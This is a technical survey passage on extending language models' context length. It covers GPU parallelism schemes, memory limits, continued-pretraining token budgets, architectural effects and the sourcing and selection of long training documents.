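In ring attention, each GPU keeps its own queries and passes its block of keys and values to the next GPU, which computes attention between its own queries and that block, then passes the block on. After a full round, every query has been compared with every key it may attend to. Each GPU combines its partial results exactly by keeping a running total for the softmax. No GPU has to hold the keys and values of the full sequence at once, and the transfers can take place while the GPUs compute.

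The all-gather method is simpler. In each attention layer, every GPU collects all of that layer's keys and values, then computes attention for its own queries. This takes more memory but makes unusual masks easy to apply, because each GPU has the keys and values for the whole sequence. Bekman and colleagues use another arrangement, Ulysses, in which the GPUs exchange data before attention so that each has all the tokens but only some of the heads. The sequence can therefore be split across no more GPUs than there are heads, which is 32 for Llama 3.1 8B.

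*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example of the all-gather method. The developers extended the context to 65,536 tokens and split each sequence across eight GPUs, so each GPU held 8,192 tokens, the length of a full sequence in pretraining. They chose all-gather because the models use both sliding windows and document masks.

This works for the 7B model because the memory needed per GPU is small. The model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so checkpointing every layer would take 17 GB for the whole 65K-token sequence, or 2.1 GB per GPU after the split. The collected keys and values of one layer take 1.1 GB, and the GPU can discard them before the next layer. At one million tokens they would take 17 GB, and the ring method's lower memory use would matter more. Models that share keys and values among several heads need less memory.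 The 32B Olmo model has eight key-value heads, compared with the 7B model's 32, so its collected keys and values for one layer take only 0.3 GB at 65K tokens.

The work also has to be divided evenly among the GPUs. Under a causal mask, the last eighth of a sequence contains 15 times as many pairs of tokens as the first eighth. Some programs therefore cut the sequence into twice as many pieces as there are GPUs and give each GPU one piece from the beginning and one from the end.

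The Olmo developers used 256 H100s for the 7B model, more than memory required. The GPUs formed 32 groups of eight, and each group processed two of the 64 sequences in a batch. By the calculation above, one group would have had enough memory, with about 14 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state per GPU, but training would have taken about 32 times as long. For the 32B model, the developers used 1,024 GPUs, and each group processed one sequence per step. Developers therefore often choose the number of GPUs for speed, and a run can work with far fewer.

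### How far small hardware reaches

For Llama 3 8B, NVIDIA found context parallelism faster than recomputation from 32K tokens upward and indispensable at one million. That holds for its own software. Other developers have since pushed the single-GPU limit much further by moving the stored activations to CPU memory as well. Bekman and colleagues added their measures one after another on a machine with eight H100s:

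| Setup for Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s | Longest sequence | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sharding, checkpointing, optimizer state in CPU memory | 32K | 17 seconds |
| + chunked logits | 160K | 2 minutes |
| + each sequence split across the eight GPUs | 1.1M | 9 minutes |
| + stored layer inputs in CPU memory | 2.4M | 44 minutes |
| + feed-forward blocks in pieces | 3.7M | 1 hour 48 minutes |

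The researchers reached 500,000 tokens on a single H100 with the weights in CPU memory too. A step of that length took almost 17 minutes, so training on one billion tokens, a small amount for context extension, would take about 23 days. At this length the obstacle is time rather than memory. They checked that their system gave the same training loss as the standard setup, but only at 32K tokens, and they did not test how well a model trained this way uses a long context.

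Li and colleagues train all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B on one H200 GPU with 141 GB of memory. Their system, OOMB, processes a sequence in chunks of a few thousand tokens and keeps only the keys and values of earlier chunks, which it moves to CPU memory. In the backward pass, it recomputes one chunk at a time. Activation memory therefore does not depend on the sequence length. Ordinary training with checkpointing ran out of memory at 128K tokens on this GPU, while the researchers state that OOMB can train at four million.

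That claim needs qualification. Li and colleagues used four H200s for the plotted runs of four million tokens or more. The advertised growth of 10 MB per 10,000 additional tokens applies to sparse attention, in which each query attends to only selected parts of the text; with exact attention, the measurements imply about 140 MB. Peak memory in these runs was 34 to 37 GB, little more than the two-byte weights and gradients occupy, so it appears to exclude Adam's state. Exact attention took 16 minutes per step at 256K tokens. If that time grows with the square of the length, a step at four million tokens would take almost three days. Li and colleagues report training losses but no long-context benchmarks.

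#### An 8B model on a 16 GB card

In July 2026, Fedosov, Sazhin and colleagues at BMW tested much more limited hardware in *Long-Context Fine-Tuning with Limited VRAM*. They trained Qwen3-8B with 4-bit QLoRA on a Quadro RTX 5000, an older workstation card with 16 GB. With ordinary dense attention, training fitted in memory at 2,048 tokens and failed at 4,096. The stored layer inputs can't explain the failure, since they take only about 1 GB at 4,096 tokens. The published configuration lists neither checkpointing nor chunked logits, so a better-tuned baseline might have handled longer sequences.

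The alternative, hierarchical global attention, trains the model on segments of 2,048 tokens. It keeps activations for the backward pass only for the current segment and moves the keys and values of earlier text to CPU memory. For each block of queries, it uses short summaries of all earlier 64-token chunks to pick the most relevant chunks, then picks small groups of tokens within them and loads their exact keys and values. This method reached 16,384 tokens with peak memory use of 15.3 GB. At that length, each query block attended to about 9% of the text. A variant that also moved most of the summaries to CPU memory reached 32,768 tokens.

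The longer runs tested only whether training fits in memory. The adapters Fedosov and colleagues evaluated were trained for 100 steps at 2,048 tokens. Perplexity on books fell from 19.19 before training to 15.50 with hierarchical attention and 15.46 with dense attention. With either adapter, the model also retrieved almost all planted facts at 4K and 8K tokens. But Qwen3-8B can handle 32K tokens without further training, so these scores don't show that the method can extend a model's context length.

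Two other limits make the method hard to use for that purpose. Gradients stop at the segment boundaries, so a mistake at token 10,000 can't change how the model encodes token 1,000. The method also leaks information, because tokens in a block share one choice of earlier chunks, and that choice depends partly on later tokens in the block. After 100 to 200 million training tokens, the model began to use this leak to predict the next token. That is well short of the one billion tokens that Lu and colleagues used to extend Llama 2 7B. Even without the leak, training on a billion tokens would take 53 days at the measured speed of 218 tokens per second.

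#### Millions of tokens on eight GPUs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached far greater lengths in *LongStraw* by narrowing what they trained. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a prompt and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their system runs the long prompt through the model once and stores only what later tokens need, mainly keys and values, rather than the activations for a backward pass. It then computes gradients for one response at a time. Memory for activations therefore depends on the length of a response, and going from two responses per prompt to eight added only 0.2 GB per GPU.

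Using 4-bit QLoRA on eight H20 GPUs with about 150 GB of memory each, the system trained Qwen3.6-27B for one step at 2.1 million tokens and eight steps at 4.46 million. The 4.46-million-token run peaked at 84 GB per GPU. Three quarters of this model's layers use linear attention, so only the remaining quarter store keys and values for the whole prompt. Processing the 4.4-million-token prompt took almost five hours, and each training step after that took a little over an hour.

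Gradients covered only the last 8,192 tokens, the response, so training could change how the model answers from a stored prompt but gave it no direct signal about how to encode the prompt. Some earlier systems that trained on whole sequences of this size used more GPUs. Zhou and colleagues cite Ring Attention, which trained a 7B model on 4.1 million tokens with 32 A100s, and ByteScale, which reached two million tokens with 1,024 GPUs. But Bekman and colleagues also used only eight GPUs to train an 8B model on sequences of 3.7 million tokens, with gradients covering the whole sequence.

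The Qwen runs were also tests of capacity with synthetic rewards, and the researchers did not measure whether the model improved at any task. The GPUs did not combine their gradients for the adapters on the key and value matrices, so the eight copies of the adapter could become different. To save time, the longer run reused the stored prompt after each update, although the changed model would have encoded it differently. In a separate test at one million tokens, the loss after four updates differed by 23% from the loss with a freshly processed prompt. A second experiment, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on 32 H20s, addressed some of these limitations. It used a real mathematics problem at two million tokens, sampled responses from the model and combined the gradients properly, but it made only one update, on responses of five tokens each.

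## How many tokens continued pretraining takes

Published token budgets for extending a model's context to 128K differ by a factor of more than 150. Part of the difference comes from disagreement about what a model still has to learn. Much of the rest arises because developers count different things, also use the training for other purposes, and start from models that vary in how easy they are to extend.

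### Teaching the ability or releasing it

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 2 models on more than 400 billion additional tokens, in sequences of up to 32K, to extend their context. The developers of XVERSE, another early long-context model, used a token count of the same order of magnitude. Training on this many tokens makes sense if using distant text is a new skill that a model can't learn from 4K sequences.

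By contrast, Fu, Panda and colleagues argued in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* that a few billion tokens should be enough. They hypothesized that a model mostly acquires the ability to use information anywhere in its input during ordinary pretraining, even on sequences of only 4K tokens, so further training only has to extend that ability to longer distances.

To test this, they trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on sequences of 80K tokens and those of Llama 2 13B on sequences of 64K, with full attention and a larger RoPE base. The text came from SlimPajama, an open imitation of the data behind the first LLaMA models, so its subjects and style were familiar. They kept the share of each source (web pages, books, code and so on) fixed and gave more weight to the long documents within it. They then ran the needle test at lengths of up to 128K on versions of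 the 7B model trained with different budgets:

| Training tokens | Result for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|
| 100 to 300 million | The loss is still falling |
| 500 million to 1 billion | Fairly good retrieval up to 80K, but not from 80K to 128K |
| 5 billion | Good retrieval up to 80K, which carries over to 128K |
| 10 billion | No further gain, and retrieval beyond 80K starts to get worse |

With five billion tokens, the 7B model scored 88.0 on the test and the 13B model 90.0, compared with 87.1 for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading long-context model at the time. The exact budget is slightly uncertain, because the paper also reports 2,000 training steps with batches of four million tokens, which would be eight billion tokens.

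Fu and colleagues take the speed of the improvement as evidence for their hypothesis, since the training included no explicit retrieval task. But the model may instead have learned retrieval quickly during this training, because long documents repeat names, quotations and variable names, and retrieving them helps predict the text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the cost is the same either way.

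A more serious limitation is that the needle test measures only retrieval. On questions about the plots of whole books, at 128K tokens, the 7B model scored 27.4, the 13B model 31.1 and GPT-4 Turbo 37.4, although all three had similar needle scores. GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model in general, so the gap may not come from long context. The experiment shows how many tokens a model needs for retrieval, but not for harder tasks. Even for retrieval, five billion tokens were enough only with the additional long documents. The same amount of unaltered SlimPajama gave almost the same loss but much worse retrieval.

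### Published budgets

Developers of large models did not settle on the low figure. A survey of extension budgets in *Olmo 3* supplies most of the 2024 and 2025 entries in the table below. Several more recent reports also give figures. The range for Apertus 1.5 is the sum over its four steps, which *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a publicly funded German consortium extended to one million tokens. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports on Metis-1.6, a pair of models that Vollmer built alone. The entry for Instella-Long, a three-billion-weight model from the chip maker AMD, comes from *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

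| Model | Year | Target length | Token budget (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 128K | 840 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 128K | 800 |
| Llama 2 models of Xiong and colleagues | 2023 | 32K | over 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 128K | 400 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 2025 | 64K | 225 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | 256K | 200 to 250 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 128K | 123 |
| Soofi S | 2026 | 1M | 101 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 64K | 100 |
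| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 128K | 100 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 64K | 100 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 64K | 50 |
| Instella-Long | 2025 | 128K | 40 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 | 2025 | 128K | under 20 |
| AFM | 2025 | 64K | under 20 |
| Metis-1.6 | 2026 | 128K | 18 |
| Llama 2 models of Fu and colleagues | 2024 | 128K | 5 |

The 400 billion tokens listed for Kimi K2 probably belong to a stage that still used a 4K context length, before a much shorter stage at 32K. If so, they were used for general training rather than context extension.

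Target length explains little of the spread in token budgets. Soofi S reached a context of one million tokens with a quarter of the budget that Xiong and colleagues used for 32K. Model size explains more, since some of the largest models have the largest budgets, but developers of larger models also tend to have more resources. A budget that is small in absolute terms can still add proportionally more to the total cost of training. The 18 billion tokens for Metis-1.6 were 2.2% of its pretraining budget, compared with about 0.8% for Olmo 3 7B and 0.4% for Soofi S.

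### What more tokens buy

The Olmo developers compared extensions trained on different numbers of tokens and found that more tokens raised RULER scores, especially on longer inputs, so they gave the 7B model 50 billion tokens and the 32B model 100 billion. Both models became worse at mathematics during the extension, although two thirds of the training text came from the previous stage's data mix. The average score on mathematics benchmarks fell from 59.8 to 54.4 for the 7B model and from 69.7 to 61.4 for the 32B model. Scores for code and general knowledge changed much less. It is unclear from these scores whether training on fewer tokens would have avoided the loss, because the data mix changed as well as the number of tokens.

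Vollmer gives more detail on where the gains flatten. Metis-1.6 consists of two mixture-of-experts models, Logos with 10.2 billion weights and Praxis with 2.9 billion. Only three of Logos's 20 layers and two of Praxis's 12 use attention. The others are Mamba-2 layers, which work much like linear attention. The models have no position encoding, so extending them from 4K to 128K required no rescaling, only further training on long documents. The table shows the results for Logos.

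| Logos | Before | After 12 billion tokens | After 18 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test at 128K (%) | 19.5 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| RULER at 4K (%) | 81.9 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| RULER at 32K (%) | – | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| RULER at 128K (%) | – | 58.8 | 60.1 |
| Loss at the end of 128K documents | 5.69 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Average of seven short tasks (%) | 62.7 | 62.2 | 62.2 |

The last six billion tokens changed little. The drop on the needle test was seven of 384 documents, and the RULER score at 128K comes from 325 samples, so its standard error is nearly three points. Either change could be due to chance, although RULER improved slightly at all three lengths. Praxis reached its best needle score, 67.7%, after six billion tokens, then fell to 66.2% and 65.6%.

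As in Fu and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain in retrieval came in the first few billion tokens. But both Metis models levelled off at retrieving about two thirds of the planted facts, though one is more than three times the size of the other. More tokens of the same kind don't appear to remove that limit, which may come from their small number of attention layers. The extension also harmed the smaller model, Praxis. Its average on the seven short tasks fell from 60.3% to 56.4%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, fell from 50.9% to 38.5%.

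Soofi S went from a context length of 8K to one million tokens in a single stage, with 48 sequences of 1,048,576 tokens in each batch. Its developers had prepared 188.5 billion tokens but stopped after 2,000 steps, or 100.7 billion tokens, because the training loss no longer improved.

A flat loss is weak evidence that a model has learned all it can about long context. The Soofi data contained few very long documents. Its mathematics sources had almost nothing beyond 64K, and 73% of the pool was examples of instructions with answers, most of them far shorter than one million tokens. Most tokens in a one-million-token sequence therefore had little related text to draw on. As with perplexity, the average loss could hide progress on the few tokens that depend on distant text. The unaltered SlimPajama run had a similar loss but poor retrieval, which shows that loss can miss such differences.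 The main benchmark comparison by Droste and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it uses the model from before the long-context stage.

The number of tokens used in continued pretraining is, alone, a poor predictor of a finished model's performance. The Olmo developers tested several base models of similar size on the same long-context benchmarks. The scores below are for inputs of 64K tokens.

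| Model | Extension budget (billions) | RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 800 | 86.9 | 40.2 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 225 | 59.9 | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 50 | 68.0 | 36.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | under 20 | 85.1 | 41.5 |

The Llama figure comes from Meta and is for its largest model. Nemotron Nano scored 25 points higher on RULER than Apertus with less than a tenth as many extension tokens. It scored close to Llama on RULER and slightly higher on HELMET. The models also differ in pretraining data, architecture and extension data. The table shows that such differences can outweigh a tenfold difference in extension tokens, but it doesn't show that extra tokens are useless.

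### What a budget counts

Extension budgets include a great deal of short text, which developers add so that the model doesn't get worse at ordinary tasks. Of the 50 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B, 33 billion came from the data mix of midtraining, a stage on selected high-quality data just before the extension. About 12.8 billion, or about a quarter of the total, came from documents longer than 32K tokens, and more than half of that came from documents into which the developers had inserted artificial exercises.

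Apertus 1.5 has a similar gap between its total tokens and its long-text tokens. At each step, most of its prepared data was a sample from the preceding stage of pretraining. For the 8B model, Xu, Turki and colleagues list about 22 to 24 billion tokens per step beyond that sample, including images, audio and artificial tasks. Over all four steps, long text documents account for about 38.5 billion of at least 200 billion tokens.

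A token budget can include tokens that the model isn't trained to predict. The artificial tasks for Apertus 1.5 8B add up to 20.6 billion tokens. One task is to count how often certain words occur in a document, and another is to restore the original order of shuffled sections. The model is trained to predict only the answers, which are a few tokens long and make up well under 1% of the total. The rest of the tokens come from the documents it needs to process to answer. They take nearly as much compute as any others but provide much less direct training signal.

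Many extension stages also serve as general training. DeepSeek V3.1 has the same architecture and target length as DeepSeek V3, which it updates, but its extension used almost seven times as many tokens. V3 had already reached 128K without the additional 717 billion tokens, so they aren't necessary for reaching that length. They may still have improved how well the model uses its context, and they probably improved many of its other abilities.

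If a developer would have trained on the tokens anyway, extending the context adds only the extra compute that longer sequences require. For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, the formula for training compute gives about 4.05 trillion FLOPs per token at 128K and 2.53 trillion at 8K. The greater length therefore accounts for at most 38% of the compute in Meta's 800-billion-token stage. The true share is lower because Meta raised the length in six steps and only the last ran at 128K. When a smaller developer extends a finished model separately, all of the compute in that stage is additional.

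Developers also extend context at different points in training. According to the survey in *Olmo 3*, Meta extended Llama 3.1 before midtraining, while the developers of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 did so afterwards. GLM-4.5's developers waited until after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers to instructions. If the extension comes early, its training data has to cover much of what midtraining would otherwise teach. Later training can focus on length but risks undoing what the model has already learned.

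Starting lengths differ even more. *From 128K to 4M* (Xu, Ping and colleagues, 2026) describes the UltraLong models, which have context lengths of one, two and four million tokens. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which could already handle 128K, and extended its context through continued pretraining. They then used instruction tuning to preserve performance on short inputs. They report leading results on several long-context benchmarks and competitive results on standard tests. But Meta had already paid for Llama's long-context training, so the cost of extending it further is a poor guide to the cost of starting from 4K or 8K.

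The training length can also differ from the target length. Instella-Long has a target of 128K, but Liu, Wu and colleagues trained it on 20 billion tokens at 64K and then 20 billion at up to 256K, because earlier work had found that training beyond the target helps. Fu and colleagues trained at 80K and relied on the results carrying over to 128K. In the 8B example, a token at 256K takes 2.3 times as much compute as one at 80K, so two training runs with the same target and number of tokens could differ more than twofold in compute.

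### How architecture changes what tokens achieve

The clearest evidence that some models are harder to extend than others comes from OlmPool, the 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues trained and extended on the same data. Pretraining took 140 billion tokens, and the 10-billion-token extension used sequences of 64K. Only the architecture and the pretraining length varied, and the researchers chose from options that recent Llama, Qwen or Olmo models had already used. They studied four of them:

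- **Normalization of queries and keys (QK norm).** The model rescales queries and keys to a standard size before it computes attention scores, which makes training more stable. Some designs also normalize the output of each block rather than its input.
- **Grouped-query attention.** Several attention heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.
- **Sliding windows.** Three out of four layers use a window of 4,096 tokens.
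- **Short pretraining sequences.** The model trains at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, which speeds up pretraining.

Each choice lowered long-context scores after the extension, usually by a small amount. Sliding windows lowered HELMET scores at 32K by one or two points, about as much as short pretraining sequences did. Normalization had the largest effect. The Olmo 3 architecture scored six points higher when it returned to the older arrangement, which normalizes inputs and omits QK norm. Adding the newer arrangement to the Llama 3 architecture lowered its score by 3.8 points.

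The combinations lowered scores much more. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by nine points on average in models with it. The worst model combined sliding windows, grouped-query attention and a form of QK norm that treats each head separately, and it scored 29.9, 47% below the best model's 56.4. The number of the four features present in a model explained 67% of the variation in scores. This count predicted scores better than a statistical model that gave each feature its own weight, which suggests that the number of restrictions on attention matters more than which ones they are.

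Standard checks before the extension would not have predicted most of the variation in later HELMET scores. Pretraining loss explained 29% of it, and a set of 16 ordinary benchmarks explained 17%. Even HELMET, which the researchers ran at 8K tokens before the extension, explained only 32%. A developer could therefore choose between two designs that look equally good on short text and discover the difference only after pretraining.

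Attention patterns offer a partial explanation. Because a head's attention shares must add up to one, they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In many models, they go to the first few tokens, which researchers call an attention sink. Models with QK norm did this less and also placed less attention on a fact planted in a long text. Stronger sinks correlated with better long-context scores, though this doesn't establish cause and explains only 38% of the variation.

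Bertsch and colleagues extended the context length of three of the architectures (Llama 3, Olmo 3 and the worst in the collection), using 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens in separate runs. All three improved with more tokens, but the differences between them stayed roughly the same. After 50 billion tokens, the worst architecture still scored lower than the Llama 3 architecture did after one billion.

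This result fits the release hypothesis fairly well. If the extension taught long-context skills from scratch, we would expect 50 billion tokens to close much of the initial gap between the models. Instead, the models seem to have different potential before the extension starts, depending on their design, and one billion tokens are enough to show which has more. The experiment also limits how widely the practical conclusion of Fu and colleagues applies. They worked with Llama 2, which has no QK norm or sliding windows. Their 7B and 13B models also lack grouped-query attention, so they have only one of the four unfavourable features, the short pretraining length. Most published extension recipes were also tested on Llama models, and the same few billion tokens may achieve much less on a different design.

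How a run divides its tokens among lengths may also matter. In a second recipe, Bertsch and colleagues used YaRN and trained on five billion tokens at 32K, then another five billion at 64K. All three models they tested this way scored lower than with 10 billion tokens at 64K. The researchers suggest this was because the models trained on fewer tokens at 64K, although the change in position rescaling may also have contributed. The three architectures ranked in the same order under both recipes.

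The OlmPool models were pretrained on far less text than most commercial models, so their differences might have faded with longer pretraining. The researchers checked this for two architectures by applying the 10-billion-token extension after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and two trillion tokens of pretraining. The gap between the two was smallest at 70 billion and fairly steady from 140 billion onward. If this holds for other designs, a developer can run a trial extension early in pretraining to learn whether a model will be hard to extend, while changing the design still wastes little compute.

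## Where long training documents come from and how they are mixed

Extending a model's context requires text in which later passages depend on much earlier ones. Most ordinary web text is too short, so developers use books, code and scientific papers, or assemble long sequences from shorter texts. They also have to decide how much short text to keep in the mix.

### How much long text exists

In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in documents of at least 64K tokens in SlimPajama, the open corpus that Fu and colleagues also used, and in the Stack, a large collection of source code.

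| Source | Tokens in documents of 64K or more (billions) |
|---|---|
| Code repositories (the Stack) | 98.8 |
| Books | 33.2 |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 15.3 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 5.2 |
| Single code files from GitHub | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia | 0.1 |
| Stack Exchange | under 0.1 |
| Web pages from C4 | under 0.1 |

All of these except the repositories belong to SlimPajama. The corpus has 627 billion tokens, so documents of 64K tokens or more make up less than a tenth of it, and more than half of the tokens in those documents come from books.

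The figure for code depends on treating a whole repository as one document. Single code files rarely reach 64K tokens, and *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) describes the long ones as mostly low-quality configuration files and build artifacts. Gao and colleagues therefore joined all the files in each repository. They did not sort the files by dependency, because leaving them unsorted should put related files further apart.

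Scientific PDFs offer a larger supply. The pool behind *Olmo 3* contains 639 billion tokens, all from PDFs of more than 8K tokens:

| Document length | Tokens (billions) | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 8K–16K | 144 | 12.7 million |
| 16K–32K | 115 | 5.1 million |
| 32K–64K | 106 | 2.3 million |
| 32K–64K, with inserted exercises | 33 | 681,000 |
| 64K–128K | 96 | 1.05 million |
| 128K–256K | 61 | 342,000 |
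| 256K–512K | 35 | 97,000 |
| 512K–1M | 22 | 30,000 |
| Over 1M | 27 | 12,000 |

Documents of 64K or more hold 240 billion of these tokens, compared with 155 billion for all the sources that Gao and colleagues counted. The number of documents falls by more than half with each doubling of length, but the number of tokens falls more slowly because each document is longer. Olmo 3 7B needed only about 17 billion tokens from the pool and used no PDFs above 64K. The Allen Institute has published the whole pool, so a small laboratory can now get long English text without collecting it itself.

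Other kinds of long data are harder to find. For Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues wanted the same amount of image data at every step of the extension, but only the 262K step had enough naturally long documents with images. Such documents covered 79% of the target at 32K, 47% at 65K and 34% at 131K, and the developers made up the rest with short ones.

### Books, code and short text

Gao and colleagues also ran the most complete set of controlled tests of how to use such documents. In each test, they trained Llama 3 8B on five billion tokens in 64K sequences, fine-tuned it on short conversations, and averaged its scores on six kinds of HELMET task at 32K and 64K. They fine-tuned before testing because some improvements appeared only once the model could follow instructions.

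To compare sources of long text, they kept 40% of the tokens short and changed the other 60%:

| Long text | Recall | Learning from examples | Long-context average | Short-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 84.1 | 67.5 | 50.9 | 66.5 |
| Scientific papers | 90.3 | 68.0 | 51.4 | 67.5 |
| Code repositories | 99.2 | 61.2 | 52.3 | 65.9 |
| Books | 94.9 | 72.2 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| Books, code and papers in equal parts | 98.3 | 66.9 | 53.3 | 66.9 |
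| Books and code in equal parts | 96.0 | 73.9 | 54.6 | 65.5 |

Code gave the best recall, perhaps because programs repeat exact names over long distances, but the worst score for learning a task from examples. Books helped with a wider range of tasks. The equal mix of books and code had the highest average, but only by 0.8 points over books alone. That lead is too small to show that the mix is better, since each mix has only one score and there is no measure of chance variation. The almost four-point advantage of books and code over long web pages is more convincing.

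The researchers then varied the share of long text. Scores on short tasks fell steadily as the share rose, while the long-context average peaked at 60% long text. Training only on long text hurt long-context tasks considerably, even though perplexity on the second half of 64K-token book excerpts kept improving. Perplexity was therefore a poor basis for choosing the mix.

Much of the damage appeared during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, recall and answering from retrieved passages improved as the share of long text rose, but both skills dropped sharply afterwards in models trained on a high share. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model specialized in long documents is a poor starting point for ordinary fine-tuning. If so, the best share may depend on the fine-tuning that follows, and they tested the shares with only one fine-tuning dataset.

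The quality of the short text mattered almost as much as the source of the long text. With the 60/40 split fixed, three standard web corpora gave average long-context scores between 52.0 and 53.0, while the study's own mixture reached 54.6. Half of that mixture is web text, and the rest is equal parts Wikipedia, instructions with answers, Stack Exchange questions, scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It also preserved short-task performance best, averaging 65.5 compared with 66.0 for the original model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it raised the score from 44.7 to 46.6, while the three web corpora lowered it to about 40.

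These choices explain why Gao and colleagues' mix did better than Fu and colleagues' recipe, which upsamples long documents within each source. Gao and colleagues trained the same model on five billion tokens mixed by that recipe. The model found every planted fact in the needle test, but its long-context average was 51.8, compared with 54.6 for their own mix.

Documents longer than the target length helped too. The researchers took a model already trained on 20 billion tokens at 64K and trained it on four billion more at either 64K or 512K. When tested at 64K, the 512K version scored higher on all four tasks compared, by 3.5 points in recall, 4.9 in ranking passages, and less than a point in the other two. A likely reason is that cutting a long document into pieces removes every connection that crosses a cut. However, in the 8B example, a token in a full 512K sequence takes 4.6 times as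 much compute as one at 64K. Books that long are also scarce, and supplied only 17% of the book tokens in the 512K stage of the final model, ProLong.

Gao and colleagues trained ProLong on 40 billion tokens, 63% of them from long documents. At 128K it scored 49.4 on HELMET, compared with 46.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was extended with 20 times as many tokens. On RULER, however, ProLong scored 71.9 and Llama 81.3. Gao and colleagues consider RULER too narrow and noisy to be reliable, but they developed their recipe on HELMET tasks, so ProLong's advantage on HELMET may come partly from tuning.

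### Why Olmo 3 uses less long text

The Olmo developers chose almost the reverse proportions, 34% long text and 66% short. In trial extensions that each trained on 10 billion tokens, a mix with 66% long text lowered the average score on a set of short tasks by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mix with 34%.

Gao and colleagues picked the mix with the best long-context average and accepted a small loss on short tasks, whereas the Olmo developers wanted to limit that loss. Olmo 3 7B also had more short-task performance to lose, because midtraining had just raised its mathematics average from 23.5 to 59.8, and every PDF in the extension mix replaces data that produced this gain. Only one of the five short tasks Gao and colleagues used tests mathematics, so their study would have been less likely to detect such a loss.

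The percentages also don't show how much long text each model trained on. In the final 50-billion-token run, 34% was 17 billion tokens of long text, while 60% in the five-billion-token tests was only three billion. A developer with a large training budget can include plenty of long text even if it makes up a small share of the mix.

A later experiment suggests that any share of long documents between a third and two thirds works about equally well. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10 billion tokens at 128K with three mixes. They filled the long part with either random documents or ones selected by a scoring method.

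| Share of long text | HELMET, random | HELMET, selected | RULER, random | RULER, selected | Short tasks, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 50.7 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 59.8 |
| 50% | 51.6 | 55.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 59.7 |
| 66% | 50.0 | 54.4 | 78.2 | 81.4 | 59.3 |

Changing the share changed the HELMET score by at most 1.6 points, while selecting better documents raised it by about four points at every share. The highest share again gave the worst results on short tasks, but only by half a point.

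Like short training text, averaging model weights can help protect performance on short tasks, and it needs no further training. Paul and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and extended models in a ratio of one to nine. Without this step, their 8B model scored 17.8 instead of 20.8 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and its long-context scores were also slightly lower.

### Selecting long documents

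A document can be long without containing connections between distant passages. A collection of unrelated abstracts, for example, teaches a model little about using distant text. The Olmo developers filtered their PDFs with gzip, a compression program. They removed the 20% that compressed most, which tends to be repetitive, and the 20% that compressed least, which tends to be garbled. This filter is quick, but it doesn't measure whether distant parts of a document are connected.

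LongPPL does so by asking an existing long-context model to predict each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent part of it. In the version that Jia and colleagues use, a token is a key token if

ln p(token, given all preceding text) − ln p(token, given the last 4,096 tokens) > 2

and ln p(token, given all preceding text) > −2.

The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. A surname that last appeared 50,000 tokens earlier might qualify. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5%, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. A document's score is the share of its tokens that are key tokens.

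To test whether such scores are useful, Jia and colleagues assembled three million documents of at least 128K tokens from Tencent's internal corpus. The documents include books, manuals, papers and web pages, mainly in English and Chinese, but no code repositories. They extended Qwen2.5-3B's context window to 128K tokens, training on six billion tokens per run and repeating each run with three random seeds. They used HELMET to choose the scoring method's settings and kept RULER for the final test.

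| Selection method | HELMET | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% key tokens in the first 64K | 55.59 | 81.31 |
| LongFilter (average benefit from distant text) | 53.37 | 79.68 |
| Prospector (dependence between pairs of passages) | 51.98 | 78.41 |
| Random long documents | 51.05 | 78.03 |
| Documents packed together to fill 128K | 50.31 | 76.81 |
| Language model judging pairs of passages | 50.18 | 77.46 |
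| Middle 60% by gzip compression | 50.08 | 77.68 |
| Middle 40% by perplexity | 49.62 | 77.25 |
| Highest 40% by perplexity | 47.41 | 75.43 |

Selecting documents by key tokens beat random selection by 4.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER. The standard deviation across seeds was only about half a point on HELMET and 0.1 on RULER. The RULER comparison is fairer because the researchers had not used RULER to set the threshold. Restoring the original proportions of each document type changed the scores by at most 0.3 points, so the gain doesn't come simply from picking more books or papers.

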